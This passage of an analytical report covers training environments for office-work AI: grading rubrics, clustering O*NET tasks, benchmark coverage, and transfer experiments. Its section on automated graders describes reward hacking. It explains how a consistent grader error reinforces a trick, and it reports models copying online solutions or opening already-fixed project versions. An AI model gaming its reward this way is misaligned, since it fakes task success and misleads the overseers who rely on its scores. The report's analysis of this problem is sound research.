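Models agreed much less under another rubric. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had several models apply the usual exposure rubric to identical tasks, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.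 When Yin and colleagues used the labels to estimate effects on employment by county, one model's labels gave a significantly negative estimate and another's gave a slightly positive one that was not significant.

The two findings are compatible. Yin and colleagues counted exact matches between labels, whereas a correlation isn't lowered when one model gives consistently higher ratings. Their rubric also covers what AI can do, and models released at different times may differ on that for good reasons. Whether a task needs a body is easier to judge, and the answer is more stable. Whether software could verify a result probably falls between these two questions in both respects, so the high agreement on the physical gate may not extend to it.

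As with the physical gate, agreement wouldn't prove the labels right. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes another index of AI exposure, whose labels three outside models reviewed using the same rubric. The paper acknowledges that their support may show only that the labels match a 2026 model's judgments. It recommends having people who have worked in the occupation review a random sample of disputed tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) proposes retrieving evidence about each task before a model labels it.

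The most useful evidence about the feasibility index would come from training. A developer could build environments for 50 high-scoring statements and 50 low-scoring ones, spend the same amount on each, and measure how much the model improves. Nobody has run this test. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink developed the rubric with RL experts and checked an early version against known deployments of AI. This is some reassurance, but companies also deploy AI for work it learned without RL.

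### Rubrics and the errors of automated graders

The argument that most office work can be graded automatically depends on rubrics. An expert may be unable to define a good market analysis in one rule but can usually list 20 things it should contain, and a model can check them one at a time. The scoring model's prompt for the feasibility index includes this argument, stating that RL can handle subjective tasks if somebody can split them into verifiable criteria. Verification was still one of the index's weakest dimensions.

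Whether an imperfect grader spoils training depends on the kind of mistake it makes. If it misjudges 15% of attempts at random, good attempts earn an average reward of 0.85 and bad ones 0.15, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction. A consistent mistake is worse. If eight of 64 attempts are correct and another four use a trick that the grader always marks correct, all 12 receive the same advantage, about +2.1, and training makes the trick more likely along with the correct method. This is reward hacking, and the trick can eventually replace the real work if it is easier to repeat.

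Models find such tricks even when the grader runs exact tests. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up a solution online or opened later versions of a project in which somebody had already fixed the bug. Another said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to this behavior over the previous year. Rubrics give a model more to exploit, because persuasive writing can satisfy a criterion without being true. For example, a reply that falsely promises the employee a refund might get full marks for addressing the complaint.

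GDPval measures ordinary grader error. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that decides whether an AI's work or a professional's is better, or calls a tie. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other doesn't, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The five-point gap should therefore be judged against the range from 50% to about 71%, of which the automated grader covers roughly three quarters.

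The experts' disagreement with one another limits how well any grader can do on this work. The automated grader, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, also agreed less with the experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. In training, a developer may well use a related model as the grader, which would repeat that kind of bias across thousands of attempts. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access and being unable to run programming languages other than Python.

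An AI judge made much larger errors on freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real commissions, such as floor plans and animated advertisements, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens the files in the proper applications and makes the same decision. The researchers tuned it on earlier models until its acceptance rate matched the human judges' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

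These figures imply that people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and 56% of the Opus ones. If a developer had used this judge for training, more than half the reward would have gone to unacceptable work. In one example, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center for AI Safety points out that AI judges are weak at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are.

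The judge did put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can still be used to track progress. But RL requires a judge to rank several attempts by the same model at the same task, and ranking different models correctly doesn't establish that it can do this.

Environment builders have an advantage over both of these graders. They invent the records, so they know where the errors are, and their grader can check the final state of the payroll database instead of judging a finished document. They can also choose versions of a duty that have a checkable result. This makes much office work easier to grade in an environment than in a freelance marketplace, but choosing only checkable versions can narrow the duty. For example, a model that trains only on pay disputes with a known answer gets no practice with disputes that depend on judgement.

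### Grading difficulty as a cost

A yes-or-no test of gradability is a simplification, because a hard task may be trainable at a higher price. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, treat the difference between tasks as one of degree. In their economic model, the productivity of machines at task i is

**productivity = fᵢ × Aᵢ^η**

Here Aᵢ is the amount of useful data for the task, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data loses value. The factor fᵢ can be read as the speed at which a task yields useful data. It is high for work that is easy to verify and low for long procedures where a reward comes only at the end.

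In one variant, machines produce nothing until they have (Cᵢ ÷ fᵢ)^(1/η) data, where Cᵢ is a fixed threshold. If η is 0.5, a task with the same Cᵢ as another but half the fᵢ needs four times as much data before a machine is of any use. Training environments could supply this initial data. Farboodi and colleagues describe paying experts to produce data as a way past this "cold start", after which ordinary use generates more.

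Their model also traces how the economy develops as tasks generate data. If data from one task doesn't help with others, the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily one task's output substitutes for another's. When σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually take over every task, including the slow ones. When σ is higher, capital can keep flowing to tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may remain partial. Even if automation becomes complete, the share of tasks left to people declines slowly, because labour stays cheaper for the last ones. If data from each task can help every other task through some chain of related work, automation becomes complete whatever the values of σ and η.

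This result is theoretical, and Farboodi and colleagues don't measure f for any real task. It suggests that work that is hard to grade well will be expensive to automate and will be automated late, but not that it will stay out of reach permanently. A developer planning for the next few years still needs a cut-off for how well a task can be graded, but the number of environments worth building should rise as graders improve.

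### The share of task statements to keep

The verification score is a better basis for that cut-off than the combined index. Of the statements that passed the gate in the earlier version, at least a quarter scored 6 or more on verification, at least half scored 4 or more, and at least three quarters scored 3 or more. The table applies those fractions to the 56% of statements that pass the gate in the current version.

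| Case | Minimum verification score | Share of all statements | Statements out of 18,838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 14% | about 2,600 |
| Middle | 4 | 28% | about 5,300 |
| High | 3 | 42% | about 7,900 |

The low case suits a developer who trusts little beyond exact checks and reference answers. The high case requires rubrics to work for nearly everything software can simulate, and the errors on freelance projects make that doubtful. The estimate takes p from the middle case, which allows a good deal of rubric grading. All three cut-offs are judgements, because the published prompt describes only the two ends of the scale. The newer model gives higher scores overall, so the same cut-offs might now keep more statements.

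A statement must also pass the simulation test. The eight scores tend to rise and fall together, with a single factor explaining 69% of their variation, so most statements that are easy to grade should also be easy to simulate. Some of this correlation may be artificial, because one model gives all eight scores in a single response and its overall assessment of a task could influence each score. If the two tests were unrelated, removing the quarter of statements hardest to simulate would lower the middle figure from 28% to 21%.

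## Grouping tasks that one environment could serve

In the middle case, about 5,300 task statements describe work that software can simulate and a grader can score. The next input to the formula is k, the average number of statements one environment serves. To find k, an analyst has to sort the statements into clusters, and the number of clusters depends on how similar two tasks must be for one environment to serve both.

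### Choosing the fewest environments

Mathematicians call this a covering problem. The analyst lists candidate environments, works out which task statements each could serve, and looks for the smallest selection that leaves no statement out. Let d(t, e) be the distance between statement t and environment e, and let r be the largest distance that still counts as close enough. Environment e then serves the set

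**S(e) = all statements t for which d(t, e) ≤ r**

The aim is to choose the fewest environments that together cover every duty statement. A simple way to find candidates is to imagine an environment built for each statement and ask which other statements it could serve.

A task statement is close enough to an environment if a builder could write realistic training tasks for that statement using the environment's existing programs and kinds of records, adding only new data and graders. By this hosting test, the payroll office environment can serve the bookkeepers' statement about processing payroll information, but not the library assistants' statement about fines, because it has no records of library loans.

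A builder can apply the hosting test before training anything, but its result may differ from coverage, which depends on whether the training helps. Practice at explaining deductions to employees in a payroll office might also help a model explain fines to library users, even though the payroll office could not host that duty. If such transfer is common, the hosting test produces too many clusters.

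Every task statement must be close to an environment, not just to another statement in its cluster. Payroll resembles bookkeeping, bookkeeping resembles invoicing, and invoicing is part of a legal secretary's job, so a method that merges any two similar statements could end up putting most office work in one cluster.

### The greedy method

With thousands of candidate environments, a computer can't try every combination. The usual shortcut is the greedy method, which first picks the environment that covers the largest wage bill. It then sets aside the statements that environment serves, picks the environment that covers the most of the remaining wage bill, and repeats until no statements are left.

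The table has six duties from O\*NET and three candidate environments. The wage bills and the judgements about which environment could host each duty are invented.

| Duty | Wage bill ($ million) | Payroll office | Accounting office | Legal office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time sheets (payroll clerks) | 400 | Yes | | |
| Compute wages and deductions (payroll clerks) | 400 | Yes | Yes | |
| Process payroll information (bookkeepers) | 900 | Yes | Yes | |
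| Prepare checks for bills and taxes (bookkeepers) | 900 | | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare invoices (legal secretaries) | 500 | | Yes | Yes |
| Proofread judicial opinions (judicial law clerks) | 300 | | | Yes |

The greedy method starts with the accounting office, which covers $2,700 million of the $3,400 million total, or 79%. Either of the other two would cover only half. That leaves time sheets, worth $400 million, and judicial opinions, worth $300 million, so the method adds the payroll office (bringing coverage to 91%) and then the legal office.

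The result is three environments, but the payroll and legal offices cover all six duties without the accounting office. The analyst can correct this by checking at the end for an environment whose duties the others already cover, and removing it. In larger problems, this check can still leave more environments than necessary.

The greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the wage bill that the best choice of the same number of environments would cover. In the example, its first choice is the best single environment, and its first two cover 91% of what the best two would. The method also ranks environments in the order needed for the coverage curve, and counts each statement's pay only once, with the first environment that serves it.

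The example also shows that k is the number of statements divided by the number of environments. Six statements give a k of 3 with two environments and a k of 2 with three, even though each environment can host three or four duties. Using the average number of duties an environment can host would count the overlaps twice and make the final number of environments too low.

### Five measures of closeness

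O\*NET's detailed activities are the most readily available measure of how similar tasks are, but they put payroll calculation and library fines in the same group. An analyst could instead group tasks by shared software, knowledge or skills, or by similar wording.

Shared software fits the hosting test best, but O\*NET lists software by occupation, not by task. Common programs also link almost all tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, 62 of which require a web browser. The tasks require 56 programs and websites in total, 30 of which appear in only one task. Rare programs should carry more weight, because two tasks that both need a payroll portal probably belong together, while two that both need a browser may have little else in common. *OSWORLD 2.0* makes a similar distinction between 25 general-purpose websites, such as email and banking, and 23 built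 for one workflow, including a payroll portal.

Knowledge is harder to use. Harris and Dahlke (2025), in *Updates to Related Occupations for the O*NET Program*, compared occupations by their work, their job titles and the importance of various fields of knowledge. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two occupations have an average similarity of 0.302 for work, 0.182 for job titles and 0.924 for knowledge. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore class most pairs of occupations as sharing knowledge. Harris and Dahlke avoid this problem by measuring how far each pair is from the average:

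**relatedness depends on the mean of (work − 0.302) ÷ 0.063, (titles − 0.182) ÷ 0.173 and (knowledge − 0.924) ÷ 0.035**

The divisors are standard deviations, so a knowledge similarity of 0.959 counts as much as a work similarity of 0.365. O\*NET staff reviewed 6,350 of the resulting matches and replaced 190, or 3%. This supports using the matches for career advice, their main purpose, although the reviewers started from the computed lists. The measure suits environments less well because it compares whole occupations, so two occupations that share one duty and differ in everything else will look unrelated.

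Text embeddings compare the task statements themselves. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used this method to compare instruction files for AI agents with every O\*NET task statement, partly because one file often supports tasks in several occupations. But embeddings can separate duties that belong together. In *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026), "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items" have a similarity below 0.6, which would make them only weakly related.

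When several O\*NET task statements are similar, the one that a piece of work is matched to can depend on the matching method. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) compares two ways of matching conversations with the AI model Claude to O\*NET tasks, one direct and one that groups the conversations first. The two sets of task counts were only weakly correlated, partly because many O\*NET tasks overlap. It is therefore safer to match work to a group of similar statements than to a single one.

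Grouping tasks by shared skill gives the largest clusters. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang et al., 2025) sorts computer tasks into categories such as data analysis, design and writing. Its examples of writing include "Prepare operational or risk reports for management analysis", a duty of financial managers, and "Draft or proofread judicial opinions, decisions, or citations", a duty of judicial law clerks. The two duties share a skill and probably a word processor, but a measure based on knowledge would separate them, since one requires finance and the other law. They would also fail the hosting test, because a company's risk data is no use for checking legal citations.

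A practical procedure would combine two of the measures. The 5,300 statements form about 14 million pairs, too many to examine closely. Embeddings could be used to find the 20 nearest neighbours of each statement, which leaves at most 106,000 pairs. A language model could then list the programs and records each statement needs and apply the hosting test, and people could check a sample. The shortlist should include doubtful pairs, because the hosting test can remove bad matches but can't recover good ones that the embeddings missed.

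### How much work existing benchmarks touch

Benchmarks are the best place to see how much the choice of category matters, because researchers have already mapped many of them to O\*NET. Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, and built two classifications from O\*NET. The top level of the domain classification has 23 job families, such as legal work or construction. The bottom level of the skill classification has the 41 generalized activities, such as "Getting Information".

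The researchers gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and a list of the categories and asked it to pick every category that applied. Because many benchmarks repeat nearly the same task, the researchers drew small batches from each one until new tasks added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks, of which GPT-5 placed 91.2% in the domain classification and 95.5% in the skill classification. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time. Many of the disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, a task to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

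Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of categories with at least one task. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain classification, matching 13 of the 23 job families, and 85.4% of the skill classification, matching 35 of the 41 generalized activities.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |
| GDPval, public set | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
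| TheAgentCompany (a simulated software company) | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| Remote Labor Index, tasks included in the study | 9 | 21.7% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |

Wang and colleagues explain the gap between 56.5% coverage of domains and 85.4% coverage of skills by noting that domains are specific to certain occupations, whereas skills are common to many. A single task in a narrow setting can require getting information, analysing data and coordinating with others, and nearly a third of the tasks they examined involve four or more skills. In the dispute over environments, someone who thinks a model mainly needs skills would conclude that builders have nearly finished, while someone who thinks it needs to practise in each occupation's setting would conclude that they are little more than halfway.

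Part of the gap arises because the domain classification includes manual job families, which most benchmarks for digital agents don't include. Many of the generalized activities apply to both digital and physical work, so a benchmark can include them without simulating anything physical. For computer work alone, the gap is probably smaller than 29 percentage points.

Both figures also overstate coverage, because a single task is enough for a category to count as covered. One legal task, for example, would count as covering the whole field of law. The nine tasks that Wang and colleagues included from the Remote Labor Index touch five job families, which is over a fifth of the total and more than twice as many as WebShop's 12,251 tasks touch, but nine tasks are very unlikely to prepare a model for five fields of work.

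The same set of tasks appears to cover much less of the work when the categories are narrower. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's 220 public tasks touch 26 of the 41 generalized activities, or 63%, but only 208 of the 1,470 task statements for its occupations, or 14%. Mercor's stricter map of the whole economy gave about 5%.

### How researchers choose a sample of work

Benchmark builders have to use a few tasks to represent many others. Their choice depends on an assumption about how similar the tasks are, but they rarely state it.

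For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, within each, chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and matched them to O\*NET statements to keep the tasks varied. This method favours large occupations and leaves out most of the smaller ones. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that GDPval and similar benchmarks cover only a small share of the relevant jobs and that their tasks are too self-contained to represent full automation.

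*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 out of 5, ranked them by total wages, and wrote 130 tasks for 35 of them. Some of these occupations also appear in GDPval, but the tasks can be quite different. Li and colleagues contrast a GDPval task, in which a reporter edits an article from a prepared packet of sources, with one of their own, which requires checking several years of water-quality data for breaches of safety limits. The first task needs little more than a word processor, while the second needs spreadsheets and federal guidance. With only a few tasks per occupation, what a benchmark covers therefore depends heavily on the sampler's judgement.

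OSWorld 2.0 worked in the opposite direction, collecting tasks first and mapping them to occupations afterwards. Trained annotators drafted about 90% of the tasks from tutorials, online discussions and their own experience. GPT-5.5 then helped write rules based on keywords, typical programs and descriptions of activities, and each task went to the group of occupations whose rule it matched best. Preparing documents had the largest wage-weighted share, at 23.8%, followed by software and database work at 17.8% and financial and operations analysis at 16.3%. Each match also has a confidence label, because a task such as formatting a file could belong to almost any office job. Since the percentages are based on which occupations the tasks resemble, they don't measure how much of each occupation's work the tasks cover.

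*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* makes the boldest assumption about how close tasks are to one another. Wang and colleagues chose 16 tasks to represent five skills, with four tasks each for data analysis, engineering and administrative computation, and two each for writing and design. For each skill, they marked which occupations had duties that the tasks represented, and found that these occupations held 70.1% to 95.2% of the employment that uses the skill. The two writing tasks are a quarterly financial report and a job description for new graduates. Letting them represent most writing was reasonable in a study of how people and AI agents work, because people had to be paid to complete every task. Planning training the same way would mean assuming that practice on those two documents also prepares a model to write court opinions. The study also left out communication and decision-making,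 so its five skills don't cover all computer work.

### One environment per cluster or one per task

The theory of RL gives one reason to expect large clusters. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the available actions, and the rules that determine how an action changes the state. The reward is separate, so one environment can support unlimited tasks. On this view, one well-built simulated payroll office is enough for payroll, bookkeeping and anything else that uses the same programs and records, and the builder only has to keep writing new training tasks.

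The failures recorded in OSWorld 2.0 are also evidence for large clusters. The strongest agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and stopped without checking the result. They seldom failed at basic control of the software. The more common weaknesses would hurt a model in any office, so practice in one setting could plausibly help in many others.

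The opposite position is that each kind of work in the long tail needs its own environment, because the details are the hard part. A general model may already know how to fill in a form but not how a particular court's filing system rejects a bad date. OSWorld 2.0 also supports this view, since more than half of its programs and websites appear in only one task. Developers also act as if variety matters. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model, says its developers combined common professional tasks into more general ones but still generated thousands of environments. That may only show that environments are easy to generate, and the developers might have done nearly as well with fewer.

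The two positions make different predictions about training:

| Measurement | One environment per cluster | One environment per long-tail task |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement on duties left out of training, in a cluster the model practised | Almost as large as on the practised duties | Small |
| Further improvement from a second environment in the same cluster | Small | Large, but only on the second environment's own duties |
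| Improvement on work with unfamiliar programs and records | Noticeable if the skill is the same | Close to zero |

If clusters were as large as O\*NET's intermediate activities, which average 57 statements each, covering the 5,300 usable statements would take about 93 environments. If clusters were the size of detailed activities, which average nine statements each, it would take about 590. With one environment per statement, it would take 5,300, and possibly more, because some statements are broad. These totals don't yet account for differences between firms.

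Some published training results are consistent with the cluster position but don't prove it. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 work tasks from 65 occupations, and a model that imitated solutions to them improved on GDPval, JobBench and a third benchmark. The gain could have come from skills that carry over or from occupations that appear in both the training tasks and the tests. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a comparison that used the same model and the same amount of training data. Environments that combined several services raised success on an office automation test to 33.33%, against 12.83% for environments with one service each. The design of environments may therefore matter as much as their number.

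A developer could distinguish the two explanations by taking a cluster formed by the hosting test, training on half of its statements, and measuring improvement on the other half and on a cluster that uses different programs. If performance improved almost as much on the untrained half as on the trained half, one environment per cluster would be enough. If it also improved on the cluster with different programs, even the hosting test would be too strict, and k would be larger than any estimate based on counting shared software.

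## Testing whether training in one environment carries over to other work

How many task statements one environment serves depends on transfer, meaning improvement on work that was not in the training environments. Several groups have trained models in one setting and tested them in others, with results ranging from clear gains to clear losses.

### A test at increasing distances

A developer could train a model in the payroll office and measure its scores before and after on work that lies progressively further away:

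- unseen time-sheet errors in the same office
- the same duties at a company with a different payroll program
- invoicing in a bookkeeper's office
- filing documents with a court

Dividing each outside gain by the gain at home gives a ratio for each distance:

**transfer ratio = gain on outside work ÷ gain on held-out tasks in the training environment**

Held-out tasks are ones the developer kept out of training. A ratio near 1 means that training in the environment helps with outside work about as much as with the environment's own tasks, and a ratio near 0 means that it hardly helps with outside work.

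The experiment needs two controls. A model in training also gets used to its harness, the software that passes its commands to the programs and returns the results, so the trained and untrained models must use the same one. The developer should also train a second copy of the model for the same length of time in an unrelated environment, such as a gas plant's control room. If both copies improve by six points at invoicing, the model has learned something general, and the similarity between payroll and invoicing explains little of the improvement. If only the payroll copy improves, payroll and invoicing probably belong in one cluster.

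### Corecraft, a simulated computer shop

The most detailed test in a single simulated company comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and environments. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), the company is an online retailer of PC parts. Its records contain more than 2,500 items of 14 types, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. The model works as a customer support agent and has 23 tools for searching and changing these records.

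The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A second model checked every final answer against an expert's rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. In the tests on Corecraft, an answer passed only if it met every criterion. After GLM 4.6 had gone through the training tasks once, its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

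The researchers also ran four outside tests. τ²-Bench Retail consists of customer service conversations at other shops. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, from managing servers to grading coursework. The two BFCL tests check whether a model issues correct commands to software, one at a time or several at once.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
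| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 | 15% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 8% |
| BFCL, several commands | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 50% |
| BFCL, single commands | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 24% |

The transfer ratio, measured in points, is 0.65 for retail service, 0.60 for Toolathlon, and 0.40 and 0.18 for the two command tests. But the model already issued over 90% of commands correctly, so the command scores had little room to rise. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the share of tasks the model failed before training. On that scale, three of the outside tests gained more than Corecraft, so the size of the ratio depends heavily on the scale used. Retail service gained more than Toolathlon on both scales, which is consistent with transfer weakening with distance, but two benchmarks of different difficulty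 are weak evidence for a trend.

Training also made the model more reliable. It solved 19 Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to Corecraft's varied tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows. But they left two important checks to future work: training on a deliberately worse version of the environment, and repeating the experiment with another base model. They also didn't compare the model with a copy trained in a different environment. Their breakdown of Toolathlon by type of work gives scores only for the trained model, so we can't tell whether scores rose more in online retail than in, say, server management.

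### Mercor's runs on professional work

Mercor's experiments start from a wider range of work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, set in 33 worlds of files and programs. Experienced professionals would need one to two hours for a typical task. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 similar tasks. The trained model, Applied Compute: Small, solved 26.6% of the corporate law tasks on the first attempt, the best score at the time. It ranked fourth by average score across all three professions, while GLM-4.7 without this training ranked 17th.

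Part of that improvement may not come from training, because Mercor tested the original and trained models in different harnesses. In a later Mercor experiment, repairing faults in a harness, such as missing software packages, raised an untrained model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%.

Training had also changed how Applied Compute's model worked. It ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for GLM-4.7, and finished in an average of 43 steps instead of 72, partly because it rarely got stuck repeating a broken command. These changes would be useful in almost any office that keeps its information in files.

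Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the same model on other benchmarks. Its score on Toolathlon rose 8.0 points to 34.6%. On GDPval, the share of its results at least as good as the work they were compared with rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. That figure comes from a single run. If Robinson used the 220 public tasks and the two scores were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

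He also used APEX, a test of professional reasoning that supplies the necessary files and requires no tools. The score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%, with the largest gains in medicine and law. Training had included corporate finance but no medicine, yet the finance score fell slightly, by less than the margin of error. This is hard to explain if models mainly learn the subject they practise. Robinson attributes the gains to the model having learned to preserve details. In one medical case, GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without specifying biopsies, which the trained model included. Another possibility is that the rubrics reward longer answers. The trained model's final answers on APEX-Agents were about three times as long.

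Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. Mercor used 1,928 tasks to train two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen. None of the training worlds or prompts appeared in the benchmark, so the test measured performance at unfamiliar companies, which are further from the training data than Corecraft's held-out tasks. The larger model's score rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor then replaced the harness with a very different one, in which the models worked only through code and files, and most of the improvement remained. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line.

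These checks make it unlikely that the models had merely learned to use one harness. They do not measure the width of a cluster, because both models were trained on all three professions. Mercor could get closer to measuring it by training one copy of a model only on law and another only on consulting, then testing each on both.

The model trained to imitate solutions to Zhu and colleagues' generated tasks was the smaller of Mercor's two Qwen models, so the results can be roughly compared with Mercor's. Its score on APEX-Agents rose from 13.4% to 25.2%, about the same gain as the 10 to 12 points Mercor reports for its models. Generated tasks from many occupations may therefore help about as much as expert tasks from the benchmark's own professions. But the solutions came from another model, GLM-5.2, and Qwen may have copied its working habits. The generated tasks may also have covered some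 of the benchmark's professions.

### From office work to software

Transfer would be most useful to a developer if it reached work with entirely different tools. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), also from Surge AI, trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no programming. The model's score rose by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can make changes to real software projects.

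Ritchie and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training to find out why. The trained model reread less material, wrote shorter changes, and ran a formal test in nearly twice as many attempts. They hypothesize that long office tasks taught the model to keep track of its goal and check its results. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports similar gains on five outside tests, two of them in software engineering. It also offers a simpler explanation for part of the change, which is that training had explicitly encouraged the model to put in effort and finish.

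Training on code has produced similar changes in behaviour. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks before and after, using the same harness both times for each benchmark. They concluded that the base model already had most of the subject knowledge, and that training had improved "a way of finishing work". For example, the trained model derived its tests from the requirements instead of from its own code. All six benchmarks involve software or command-line work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same habits would help with other work, such as payroll.

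Surge AI and Mercor profit from evidence of transfer because it makes each environment or task more valuable to a buyer. Very strong transfer would eventually hurt them, since developers would need fewer environments. But a company with a limited catalogue has more to gain from showing that its products help widely. Neither company has an obvious reason to publish a training run in which scores outside the training environment fell.

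### Independent studies and their failures

Researchers who don't sell environments have found much weaker transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before RL. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models, but 12 of the 18 did worse outside their training areas. Six of those 12 also did worse inside them, so some of these training runs worked badly overall.

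The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, code, or questions that require knowledge of other subjects. No copy improved significantly on the other two areas combined. Mathematics training did help with code, and knowledge training helped with mathematics, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The models only answered questions and did not work in an office environment, so the result is more informative about subject knowledge than about tool use.

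In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to the experiment described above. They trained models separately in five environments (online shopping, web search, household chores, a crafting game and a simple grid world) and tested each model in all five. On average, a model gained about 46 points in its own environment and 3.4 in the others, a transfer ratio of 0.07.

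Transfer between environments varied widely by pair. For the larger of the two models, training on web search raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training on the grid world lowered it to 10.3%. Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Training the same model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60 points, compared with 64 points from training on the hard tasks themselves. This supports counting each environment once, regardless of how many training tasks it contains.

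Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training a model in one environment usually lowered its success in others. They used four environments and two versions of a starting model. Training raised success in the practised environment by 20 to 61 points, but success elsewhere fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Some of this decline was forgetting. One starting model had just learned to shop online, and its shopping score dropped from 34.4% to 15.0% after it practised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

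Similarity between environments predicted the losses poorly. ALFWorld simulates household chores, and SciWorld has similar tasks in a laboratory. Yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13%. Liu and colleagues found that models lost less ability in other environments when the training environment presented a lot of information and required long plans. Adding irrelevant text to the training environment usually reduced the losses too. Transfer therefore depends on an environment's design as well as the work it simulates, and a method that groups tasks only by their descriptions will miss the effect of design.

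| Experiment | Model size (billion parameters) | Gain at home, in points | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | 357 | 11 | Gains of 2 to 7 points |
| Xi and colleagues | 3 and 7 | 15 to 79 | Average changes from −3 to +7 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 20 to 61 | Losses in 16 of 18 comparisons |

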